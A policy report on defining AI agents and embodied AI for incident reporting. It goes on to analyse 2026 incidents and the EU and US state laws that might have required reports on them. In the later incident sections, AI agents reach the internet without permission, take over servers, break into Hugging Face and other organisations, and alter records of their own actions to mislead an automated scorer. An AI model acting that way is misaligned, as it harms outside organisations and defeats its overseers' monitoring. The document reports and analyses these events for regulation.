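A regulator could define agents more concretely by their permissions, covering any system whose model can cause it to spend money, run code or change data in outside systems. IMDA calls the range of actions an agent is permitted to take its "action-space" and treats it separately from autonomy. This range depends partly on whether the agent can reach only a sandbox (an isolated environment from which its tools cannot affect other systems), the organisation's internal systems, or external services. It also depends on whether the agent can change data or only read it.

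The deployer is usually in the best position to check an agent's permissions, since it issues the passwords, spending limits and access rights. An auditor can attempt a forbidden action and see whether the system blocks it. Other companies may also hold evidence, such as the bank that set a card's limit. NIST (2026) has asked for comments on how organisations could identify agents, authorise them and audit what they do. Common standards for this would make checks easier. A developer is less well placed to check if its customers connect the agent to their own tools. Before a sale, it can report only the permissions the product supports.

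This approach works less well for agents whose main tool is an entire computer and browser. IMDA points out that such agents can do anything a person could do with that computer, without needing a separate tool for each action. An agent's list of permissions might therefore contain only "browser", which covers both reading the news and transferring all the money out of a bank account.

A firm could stay outside the definition by having its agent fill a shopping basket and leave payment to the user. A regulator might welcome this, because it removes some of the risk. It would be more troubling if a firm avoided the definition by splitting the system. The agent could write an instruction to a file, and a separate script with its own permissions could carry it out. Formally, the agent would only be able to write files. To close this gap, the definition would have to cover everything that follows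 from the model's output without another human decision, including the actions of other scripts, agents and suppliers.

### Six systems under the three approaches

The table applies a simple version of each test to six invented systems. Under the features test, a system counts as an agent if its model plans its own steps and uses tools, with or without memory. Under the degree test, it counts if the user's role is consultant, approver or observer. Under the permissions test, it counts if the model's output can cause the system to spend money, run code or change outside systems.

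| System | Features | Degree | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that searches the web to answer questions | Yes, if it plans its own searches | No: the user directs each exchange | No: it only reads |
| A coding agent that edits and tests a company's software | Yes | Depends on how often it must ask | Yes: it runs code |
| A nightly script that asks a model which refunds to approve, then pays them | No: the steps are fixed | Yes: nobody is involved | Yes: the model's answer releases money |
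| A purchasing agent that asks before spending more than €80 | Yes | Yes: the user is an approver | Yes: it spends money |
| Three agents that together research, write and send a newsletter | Yes | Unclear: an agent's "user" may be another agent | Yes: one of them sends emails |
| A research agent confined to a laboratory's sandbox | Yes | Yes, if it works alone | Yes for running code, but it changes nothing outside |

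Only the purchasing agent gets a plain yes in every column. The refund script is the hardest case. It could pay a thousand wrong refunds before anyone arrived at work, but Osmond and Jego would presumably not call it an agent, because it has no loop and the model can answer only yes or no.

Feng and colleagues define a user in a way that includes both people and other AI systems. The newsletter agents show why this is a weakness, because a company could truthfully report that a "user" approves everything its writing agent does, even if that user is also software. A useful report would describe human involvement across the whole group of agents. It would also cover their combined permissions. If one agent can read customer records and another can send emails, the two together could leak the records even though neither could do so alone.

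Whether to include the laboratory agent depends on the type of report. There is little reason to list it in a public register of products, but more reason to include it in an organisational report, because the sandbox is a safeguard that a company should be able to describe.

For most reporting, permissions seem the best threshold, with autonomy as a detail to report. NIST's wording is close to what is needed. It covers models that have tools and some discretion over their actions, and that can make lasting changes outside the system. The company could then report how far people are involved in each type of action. For example, its purchasing agent might search freely, spend up to €80 without asking and need approval for anything more. A single autonomy level for the whole product would hide those differences. However, this definition would leave out the web-search chatbot and, unless a regulator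 added it specifically, the laboratory agent. Companies would also argue about whether a yes-or-no answer, as in the refund script, counts as discretion.

### Does reporting need a category for agents at all?

One objection to defining agents separately is that reporting duties should depend on harm. If an agent and a simple script each pay out €10,000 in wrong refunds, the shop loses the same amount. The OECD already defines incidents and hazards by harm, whatever the type of AI system, and leaves each country to decide which ones to cover. A separate category could also give companies a new reason to say that an incident didn't count.

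The objection is largely right for incident reports. A general form can include questions about tools, permissions and human approval, which reporters answer when they apply.

But organisational reports and registration need a scope before any harm occurs. A company with no accidents must still know whether it has to describe its controls on agents or register a product. Activity logs and exposure data also need a scope in advance, because companies can supply them only if they have already been recording the tasks of an agreed group of systems.

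Regulators could set the scope of harm-based duties by use, as the EU does with its list of sensitive purposes. This works for an agent built to screen job applicants, but less well for one that can operate any website, because such an agent has no single purpose. An agent also generates its steps as it goes, as Osmond and Jego point out, so its developer cannot foresee all of them. A regulator could keep the list of uses and add a threshold based on permissions for general-purpose agents.

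Borderline cases would remain, but they matter less in periodic reports than in incident reports, because a company that wrongly leaves an agent out of one year's report can add it the next. The EU AI Act gives providers only days to report a serious incident, and they should not be able to spend that time arguing about whether a product is an agent.

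## Which physical systems should count as embodied AI?

The grocery robot is an easy case, because AI chose its route and it moved by itself among people. Many machines are less clear, and governments have not agreed on which ones to include. The ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025), a report from the United Nations agency for digital technologies, records that there is no clear international consensus on how AI agents, agentic AI, physical AI and embodied AI differ. ("Physical AI" is a term that robotics companies often use for much the same machines as "embodied AI".)

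Perlo and colleagues define embodied AI as having both an agent's autonomy and a robot's body, and they sort its risks into four classes. Physical risks are deliberate or accidental injuries, and informational risks include lost privacy and false information. Economic risks include unemployment and concentrated power, and social risks include discrimination and unhealthy attachment to machines.

Incident reports work better for harms that occur at a particular time and place, such as a robot knocking someone over, than for harms that don't occur as a single event, such as a fall in warehouse wages.

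Perlo and colleagues also describe embodied AI as learning through perception and action. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) contrasts pre-programmed industrial robots with embodied systems that learn by continually sensing and moving. Read literally, this would exclude a driverless car whose software stays fixed between updates. Osmond and Jego found the same mistake in definitions of software agents. *Embodied AI decoded #1* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, describes embodied AI more simply as AI that operates in a physical form. For reporting, a machine should count as embodied AI if AI directs its movement, whenever the learning took place.

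### Robots, machinery and driving levels

ISO (2021), the international federation of standards bodies, defines a robot in its vocabulary standard, ISO 8373, as a programmed mechanism that has powered movement and "a degree of autonomy" and that travels, handles objects or positions something. Autonomy means that it can perform its intended tasks without human intervention, based on its current state and what it senses. ISO is consulting its members on a draft of the next edition, which keeps this definition (ISO, 2025).

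ISO's definition depends on movement and autonomy, and doesn't mention AI. A cart that follows a painted line and stops when a sensor detects a foot could qualify even if it ran only a few lines of ordinary code, because ISO sets no minimum degree of autonomy. EU drone rules are more precise about autonomy. According to Perlo and colleagues, they distinguish autonomous drones, which can navigate changing conditions without the pilot, from automatic ones, which fly a pre-planned route. ISO's definition also doesn't measure danger, because its purpose is to keep technical terms consistent.

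The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is a product-safety law that replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It defines machinery mainly as linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system that does not rely directly on human or animal effort. The definition does not require autonomy, so it covers a circular saw.

The parts must also come together "for a specific application". This wording fits a saw better than a humanoid robot that both folds laundry and carries boxes. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must never act beyond their "defined task and movement space". The manufacturer of a general-purpose robot would have to either define its task so broadly that the limit restricts little, or sell the robot for fewer purposes.

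The regulation excludes most road vehicles and aircraft, largely because other laws cover them, so driverless cars and drones, probably the best-known embodied AI systems, generally don't count as machinery. The grocery robot probably does, but the regulation may not cover all of its risks. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) extends the law to road vehicles that have no specific EU law, such as e-scooters, except for risks from "circulation on public roads". If a cycle path counts as a public road, the law would cover the risk of the robot's lid trapping a finger, but not the accident that broke the cyclist's hip.

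Whether a product is machinery has mattered more since July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, stopped most of the AI Act from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI, including monitoring and incident reporting, to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) accordingly describes that regulation as the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The grocery robot's manufacturer would therefore probably report the cyclist's fall under the new machinery rules, if they cover it, rather than directly under Article 73.

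The usual scale for cars is SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. Its levels depend on who performs the driving task and who takes over when something goes wrong.

| Level | Who drives | Who takes over if the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking | The human |
| 1 | The human, with continuous help with either steering or speed | The human |
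| 2 | The system steers and controls speed, but the human must watch the road | The human |
| 3 | The system, under certain conditions | The human, when the system requests it |
| 4 | The system, under certain conditions | The system |
| 5 | The system, wherever a human could drive | The system |

A driving system counts as automated at Levels 3 to 5, where it performs the whole driving task while it is on. The level can have legal consequences. Perlo and colleagues note that under German liability law, a person still counts as the driver at Level 3, while at Level 4 an owner-like "keeper" is strictly liable for injuries.

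A high automation level doesn't mean that a vehicle is especially dangerous. A Level 4 shuttle may drive around a campus at 15 km/h, while a Level 2 system may steer a car at 130 km/h with a driver who has stopped paying attention. The scale is also hard to apply outside driving. A humanoid might wipe a table by itself but need help with a kitchen knife, so it isn't obvious what level to assign it for housework.

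### Five hard cases

The table applies the other three definitions to five systems that are difficult to classify.

| System | Robot under ISO 8373? | EU machinery? | Embodied AI, on Perlo and colleagues' account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A humanoid that a remote operator controls part of the time | Yes | Probably | Yes, at least when it acts by itself |
| A fixed factory arm with a new, learned controller | Yes, as before | Yes, as before | Yes, but not with its old controller |
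| A robot steered by a general language model | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| A household robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if AI guides it |
| A software agent that opens a valve in a chemical plant | No | Not the agent itself | No |

ISO defines a "robotic device" as a mechanism that lacks some characteristic of a robot, and gives a teleoperated manipulator as an example. A humanoid under constant human control would presumably also be a robotic device. But ISO's draft allows for mobile robots that also have remote controls, and it includes a semi-autonomous mode in which a person and a program steer together and either may override the other. A humanoid that works autonomously for part of the day is therefore still a robot when someone controls it remotely.

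Companies should have to report accidents whether the robot was in autonomous mode or under remote control, and state who or what was in control just before the accident. Suppose a humanoid robot is carrying a pan of hot oil and its software loses track of the table. A remote operator takes control two seconds before the oil spills on someone. If companies had to report only accidents in autonomous mode, they could leave this one out.

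On Perlo and colleagues' account, a change in software can turn a factory arm into embodied AI, even if the arm looks the same. The European Union has a stricter category for machine-learning systems that have "self-evolving behaviour" and ensure a safety function, such as stopping the arm when someone comes close. An outside body must assess these systems.

The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the regulation does not explicitly define self-evolving behaviour in technical terms. The phrase could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or any system whose behaviour comes from training. Intertek expects it to apply much more broadly than many engineers would assume.

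Even a broad reading might not cover the arm's new controller. Under the European Union's Omnibus, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for automation or better performance do not qualify. A model that controls when the arm stops would count, but one that controls where it swings might not, even though an error by either could injure someone.

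A language model has no body of its own, but once someone connects it to a robot, it can control the robot in more than one way. Perlo and colleagues describe vision-language-action models, which generate movements much as a language model generates text, one small unit at a time. In the grocery robot, the model only plans the route, and other software turns the wheels.

A robot controlled by an AI model should count as embodied AI whether the model runs inside the robot or on a distant server. ISO's definition of a robot includes the control system and does not specify where that system's hardware must be. A practical test is whether a different output from the model would have led to a different movement, without a human decision in between.

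The model's developer may not know that a customer has put the model in a robot. Freshfields notes that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models can apply even if the robot is not high-risk. Those rules cover matters such as documentation and, for advanced models, systemic risks. An investigator will not learn from them how fast the robot was moving or what it was carrying.

ISO lists cleaning among the tasks of service robots for personal use. The European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that are covered by EU laws on electrical or radio equipment, as a robot vacuum cleaner normally would be. A larger machine that scrubs supermarket floors would probably count as machinery, even with similar software.

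The exclusion for household appliances does not depend on weight or strength, so a company selling a 60-kilogram humanoid for housework might argue that it qualifies. A robot vacuum cleaner is much less likely to injure anyone, but it can carry a camera through every room. Perlo and colleagues warn that mobile robots can collect data in places that fixed cameras and microphones cannot reach.

A software agent with no body can directly cause physical harm. Suppose an agent schedules production at a chemical plant and can send commands to the plant's control system. If it opens the wrong valve and chlorine escapes, no person has made a decision between its command and the leak. This is a counterexample to Perlo and colleagues' argument that virtual AI can cause harm, but not directly in the physical world.

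NIST's description of agent systems would already cover this agent, because it can make lasting changes outside itself. But a form designed for software incidents might have fields for the agent's tools and permissions and none for what gas escaped, how many people breathed it in or whether an automatic shut-off worked.

### Body, harm or setting?

A rule based on whether a system has a body would be the easiest to apply, since an inspector can see whether a machine moves. But it would cover every robot vacuum cleaner and miss a software agent operating at a chemical plant.

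The capacity to cause physical harm is a criterion that better fits the purpose of these reports, but it is harder to measure. One possible measure is kinetic energy, which is half an object's mass multiplied by the square of its speed. A 40-kilogram delivery robot moving at 6 km/h has about 56 joules, while a two-tonne car at 50 km/h has about 193,000 joules, roughly 3,500 times as much. Kinetic energy is a useful guide to how badly a collision could hurt someone, but it doesn't account for the danger of hot oil or chlorine, or for injuries like that of the cyclist, who broke a hip without touching the robot.

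A regulator could instead ask whether a foreseeable error could injure someone. The European Union already requires machinery manufacturers to make similar judgements by assessing the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The setting matters too, because a robot arm behind a fence is less dangerous than the same arm beside a hospital bed. Perlo and colleagues want safety certification to reflect both a system's capabilities and the sensitivity of its surroundings, so that a child's toy and a driverless limousine face different tests. According to Freshfields, the AI Act's high-risk category likewise depends on a system's function and context, not on whether it is a robot. But the setting can change after sale, for example if a robot designed for warehouses ends up in a school, and the manufacturer may never find out.

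Capacity for physical harm therefore seems the best basis for deciding what to cover. Reporting on physical risks would apply to AI systems that can move a machine or change a physical process without a further human decision, if a foreseeable error could injure someone. The agent at the chemical plant would still be a software agent, but its operator would have to answer the questions about physical harm. "Embodied AI" could keep its ordinary meaning of a machine whose movement AI directs.

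The setting could then determine how much a company reports. The manufacturer of a robot vacuum might report only serious accidents, while a care home with a humanoid robot might also report the hours the robot worked near residents.

The main weakness of this approach is that companies would judge their own products and have a reason to underestimate the danger. Regulators could reduce the problem by listing some machines that always count, such as driverless cars and full-size humanoids.

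### Changes after sale

A machine can become embodied AI without any change to its hardware. The factory arm did when it received a learned controller, and a remotely operated humanoid would if an update let it work without an operator.

Many updates will not meet the European Union's test for major changes to machinery. A "substantial modification" is one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. Anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, except private individuals who modify their own machines for their own use.

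An update the manufacturer planned from the start is therefore not a substantial modification. According to the European Union's preamble, the original risk assessment should already cover software updates the manufacturer foresaw at the time of sale. This makes sense for routine improvements, but less sense if a company sells a humanoid to stack shelves and promises new skills every month, because the company can foresee the updates without knowing what they will enable the robot to do.

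Perlo and colleagues ask whether the original manufacturer should remain responsible when a newly released model runs on existing hardware. They also note that Chinese officials have announced rules on over-the-air updates for autonomous vehicles, because these updates can hide defects or contain bugs.

Some of the necessary records will exist, because the European Union requires machinery to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Systems with self-evolving behaviour must also keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. But both sets of records serve only to prove compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request. The version log covers only safety software, so it might not show that a new route-planning model was installed the day before the grocery robot took the cycle path.

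Incident reports should name the version of every model that influenced the machine's movement. Companies should also notify the regulator when an update changes who controls a machine, where it may go or what it may handle. Requiring a notice for every bug fix would make those changes hard to find among thousands of trivial ones.

### Military and police machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes weapons, as well as machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it has no general exemption for the police. Perlo and colleagues mostly leave out military and police robots but argue that these also need urgent attention from policymakers.

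There are good reasons to exclude military systems from reporting requirements. Armed forces keep many capabilities secret, and a weapon that injures its intended target is working as designed. These reasons are weaker when a driverless supply truck hits a civilian on a public road, or when an army finds a steering fault in a drone that the manufacturer also sells to farmers.

The exclusion for machinery covers only machines that are "specially designed", so an ordinary commercial robot stays within the regulation's scope even if a police force buys it. A reporting rule could go further and require manufacturers to disclose any fault found by a military customer that also affects the civilian version. The report could describe the fault and the affected versions without revealing where the military was using the machine.

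## Which agent incidents does the law require companies to report?

During 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' computer systems, mostly during testing. The laws that might have required a report were very new. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California's law took effect later, and those of New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

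Nobody appears to have been physically injured in any of these incidents, and most of the laws require a report only if there was injury or very large losses.

### How the attack on Hugging Face became public

The best-documented incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. A research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release was mostly responsible for the incident, but a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

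These are the main dates in the technical report that OpenAI later published:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees agents reach the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity. Responders trace it to a security test, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal server, and they shut it down. |
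| 6–7 July | OpenAI tells the developer of the server's software about a flaw, then resumes security tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate its agents. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
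| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its agents' role. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside researchers publish detailed reports. |

About 700 agents joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

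On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face the day it found the connection and told the public a day later.

So the long delay was in recognising the problem. The public disclosure came eight weeks after agents were first seen on the internet and 24 days after the June alert. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also reports that in early July its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents communicating with one another. A legal deadline that starts when a company understands what has happened would have changed little here.

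OpenAI also notified the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* mentions this notice but doesn't give its date.

The August reports gave the public far more detail. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the warnings that OpenAI had missed or not acted on. But METR's investigators, who included a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside their scope. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI for information about the earlier warnings, which matter most for deciding when a report should have been due.

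### Who found out about the other incidents

In Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before telling the government, and then emailed an inbox for general public enquiries. OpenAI has since apologised and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation.

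Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, and published its own report on what happened.

Two further OpenAI cases never led to a formal report to the AI Office. In September, independent security researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. They said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. In the other case, agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum. According to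 Euractiv, the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no incident report.

Each company decided for itself whom to tell and when. The delays are hard to compare because the companies were not all waiting for the same thing. OpenAI wanted to complete an investigation before telling Australia, while nobody outside Google has explained its two-month delay. In the RubyGems case, OpenAI disputes that there was much to report.

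### What the EU counts as a serious incident

Besides Article 73, which applies to high-risk systems, the AI Act requires serious incident reports under Article 55, which covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful models on the market. According to the text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. They must also inform national authorities where appropriate.

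Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its result. In the wording that DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reproduces, an incident or malfunction must directly or indirectly lead to at least one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
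- serious harm to property or the environment

The attack on Hugging Face did not kill or injure anyone. The attack is also hard to call an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Many developers rely on Hugging Face, but a website for sharing AI models is not obviously comparable to a power grid. The disruption also seems reversible, because a company can replace stolen passwords and rebuild servers.

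Fundamental rights are a more plausible basis for requiring a report, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as one of them. The agents obtained users' login credentials and what OpenAI calls limited internal data. If these included personal data that Hugging Face had a duty to protect, someone could argue that the attack led to a breach of that duty. But Fischer and Presta note that most reported attacks by agents exposed no personal data.

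The remaining question is whether the agents harmed property. They copied private code and gained high-level control over servers, and both companies then had to investigate and repair the damage. It is unclear whether copied code is "harmed" if its owner still has it, whether the cost of the clean-up counts, and how large that cost must be. DLA Piper points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that companies have complained that it is hard to build reporting procedures around them.

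Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether the definition covered the attack. Fischer and Presta think it arguably did not. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it did, but that similar incidents in future may fall outside it. In this attack, agents took over production servers at another company, so whether the definition covers milder incidents must be even less certain.

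The Commission has stated in guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. On that reading, the attack on Hugging Face clearly qualifies. The takeover of OpenAI's own server, which responders discovered on 5 July, might qualify too, even though it harmed nobody outside the company. But the guidance is not binding, and a company contesting a fine could argue that a breach counts only if it produces one of the four listed outcomes.

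OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident but not the ones involving RubyGems and the German website. Euractiv infers from this that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" fairly narrowly. That seems plausible, although OpenAI could also have reported the Hugging Face incident out of caution, without believing that it had to.

### How quickly a report is due

"Without undue delay" gives no number of days. The numbers come from the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories, including OpenAI, promise a first report within a period that depends on the harm:

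| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The period begins when the company learns that its model was involved. Signatories send an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

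OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, so under the five-day limit its first report was due by 25 July. If OpenAI had classified the attack only as serious harm to property, it would have had until 4 August. The company chooses the classification itself, when it may know very little about the damage.

### Does the duty apply to a model in testing?

A more basic problem for the EU is that the most important model in the incident was never on sale. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reads this exclusion together with the Act's definitions of "provider", someone who places a model on the market under its own name or trademark, and "placing on the market", making the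 model available in the EU for the first time. Until a company does that, it arguably has no general-purpose AI model under the Act and is not a provider, so Article 55 would not bind it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* draws the same conclusion.

This argument is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI labels only the prototype "internal-only". Agents running on each model took part in the intrusion. If a company already sells a model, it is hard to see why testing it internally should suspend the duty to report. A regulator could therefore base a case on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would have to show what that model's agents did among hundreds of others, and the case would be weaker the smaller their part was.

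The research exclusion makes sense for most research. A university team that trains an experimental model for a few weeks and then deletes it should not need lawyers to do so. The exclusion makes less sense for a prototype that runs in hundreds of copies and can reach other people's computers. Hugging Face suffered the same damage from a prototype as it would have from a commercial model.

The Commission may be able to punish a company for poor precautions without deciding whether the company had a duty to report the incident. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Some legal experts doubt that the Act covers such failures either.

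### Where the EU's inquiries stand

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. On 29 August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the office had sent its first formal requests for information. Huxiu reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents themselves. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen has said in general terms that the requests cover security (including whether models can break out of their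 environments), external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any EU-based organisations.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which it could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that officials were "currently assessing" the replies. Stanciuc adds that a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its annual sales.

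### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, broadly those trained with the most computing power, to report "critical safety incidents". The statute lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
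2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for single incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

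OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but the law does not require companies to report a loss of control that injures nobody. The agents presumably caused far less than $1 billion in damage to Hugging Face, and they did not steal the weights of OpenAI's models.

The deception category comes closest to applying. Agents worked on ways to alter the records of their own actions because they believed that an automated scorer would read those records. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The evaluation was supposed to measure hacking ability, so one could argue that OpenAI had not designed it to provoke deception. The law leaves the developer to make the first judgement about whether the agents were trying to get around OpenAI's monitoring or just trying to get a better test score, and whether their behaviour demonstrated a materially higher risk of a catastrophe.

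California officials concluded that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. If the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

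SB 53 gives the state some earlier information. Developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which the office keeps confidential. These summaries describe what a company thinks might go wrong, but the company doesn't have to include problems that have already occurred in tests.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 shorten the deadline to 72 hours. That would help victims and regulators, but only if an incident meets the legal definition of a reportable incident. Fischer and Presta find that both laws use essentially the same definition as California, and that none of the 2026 breakouts has clearly met it. Illinois goes further by explicitly regulating model development, according to Huxiu, although the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin with deployment.

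### The wider definitions that lawmakers dropped

An earlier version of New York's bill might well have covered the attack. Under that version, an incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The bill's examples included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the "escape" of a model, and a loss of human control. A spokesperson for the bill's author in the state Senate confirmed that it could apply to events that had not yet led to harm.

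California also considered broader rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, and late amendments to its successor, SB 53, limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told the news site Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Wiener has an interest in defending his bill, but OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have also called for a stronger SB 53 since the attack.

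*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that the United States has no general duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notices when certain kinds of personal information leak. These rules can easily make the victim of an attack responsible for reporting it. If the agents had taken customers' personal data, Hugging Face would have had to notify people about an attack carried out by another company's software.

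The table brings the tests together for the Hugging Face incident.

| Test | Did the incident meet it? | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU: one of the outcomes in Article 3(49) | Disputed. Harm to property is the likeliest basis. | "Without undue delay" |
| EU: a cybersecurity breach, under the Commission's non-binding guidance | Yes | 5 days for signatories of the code |
| EU: a model on the market, under Article 55 | Not the research prototype. Arguable for GPT-5.6 Sol. | Not applicable |
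| California: SB 53 | No, according to state officials | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life |
| New York: RAISE Act | Not yet in force. Probably no, since the definition is much the same as California's. | 72 hours |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Not yet in force. Probably no, for the same reason. | 72 hours |
| New York: earlier text of the bill | Probably yes, as evidence of increased risk | Never took effect |

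### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI starts from the observation that the public learned about the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the AI developers' own announcements. Several jurisdictions already required incident reports, so Kara concludes that there must be important gaps in the requirements. The brief makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

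1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute actions to particular agents.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
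7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

If the law covered training, evaluation and internal use, there would be no need to argue about whether a prototype is on the market. The law would also cover the settings where these incidents have tended to happen. During a test, a developer may deliberately switch off safeguards that customers would have, as OpenAI did. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. This lowers the risk for ChatGPT's users, but a law limited to released products would leave out some of the most dangerous conditions.

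Reports of near misses could provide a warning before serious harm occurs. Under a rule that covered testing but still required serious harm, the Hugging Face incident would have been reported only after the damage, and the earlier events on OpenAI's own systems would not have required a report.

Whether the two changes would have made a difference depends on which event the deadline is counted from and how long the company has to report. Suppose the law had covered near misses in testing, and OpenAI had accepted that the takeover of its server on 5 July was one. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due on 8 July, three days before agents broke into Hugging Face. A regulator would have had little time to read the report and respond, but having to file it might have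 made OpenAI think harder about resuming its tests on 7 July.

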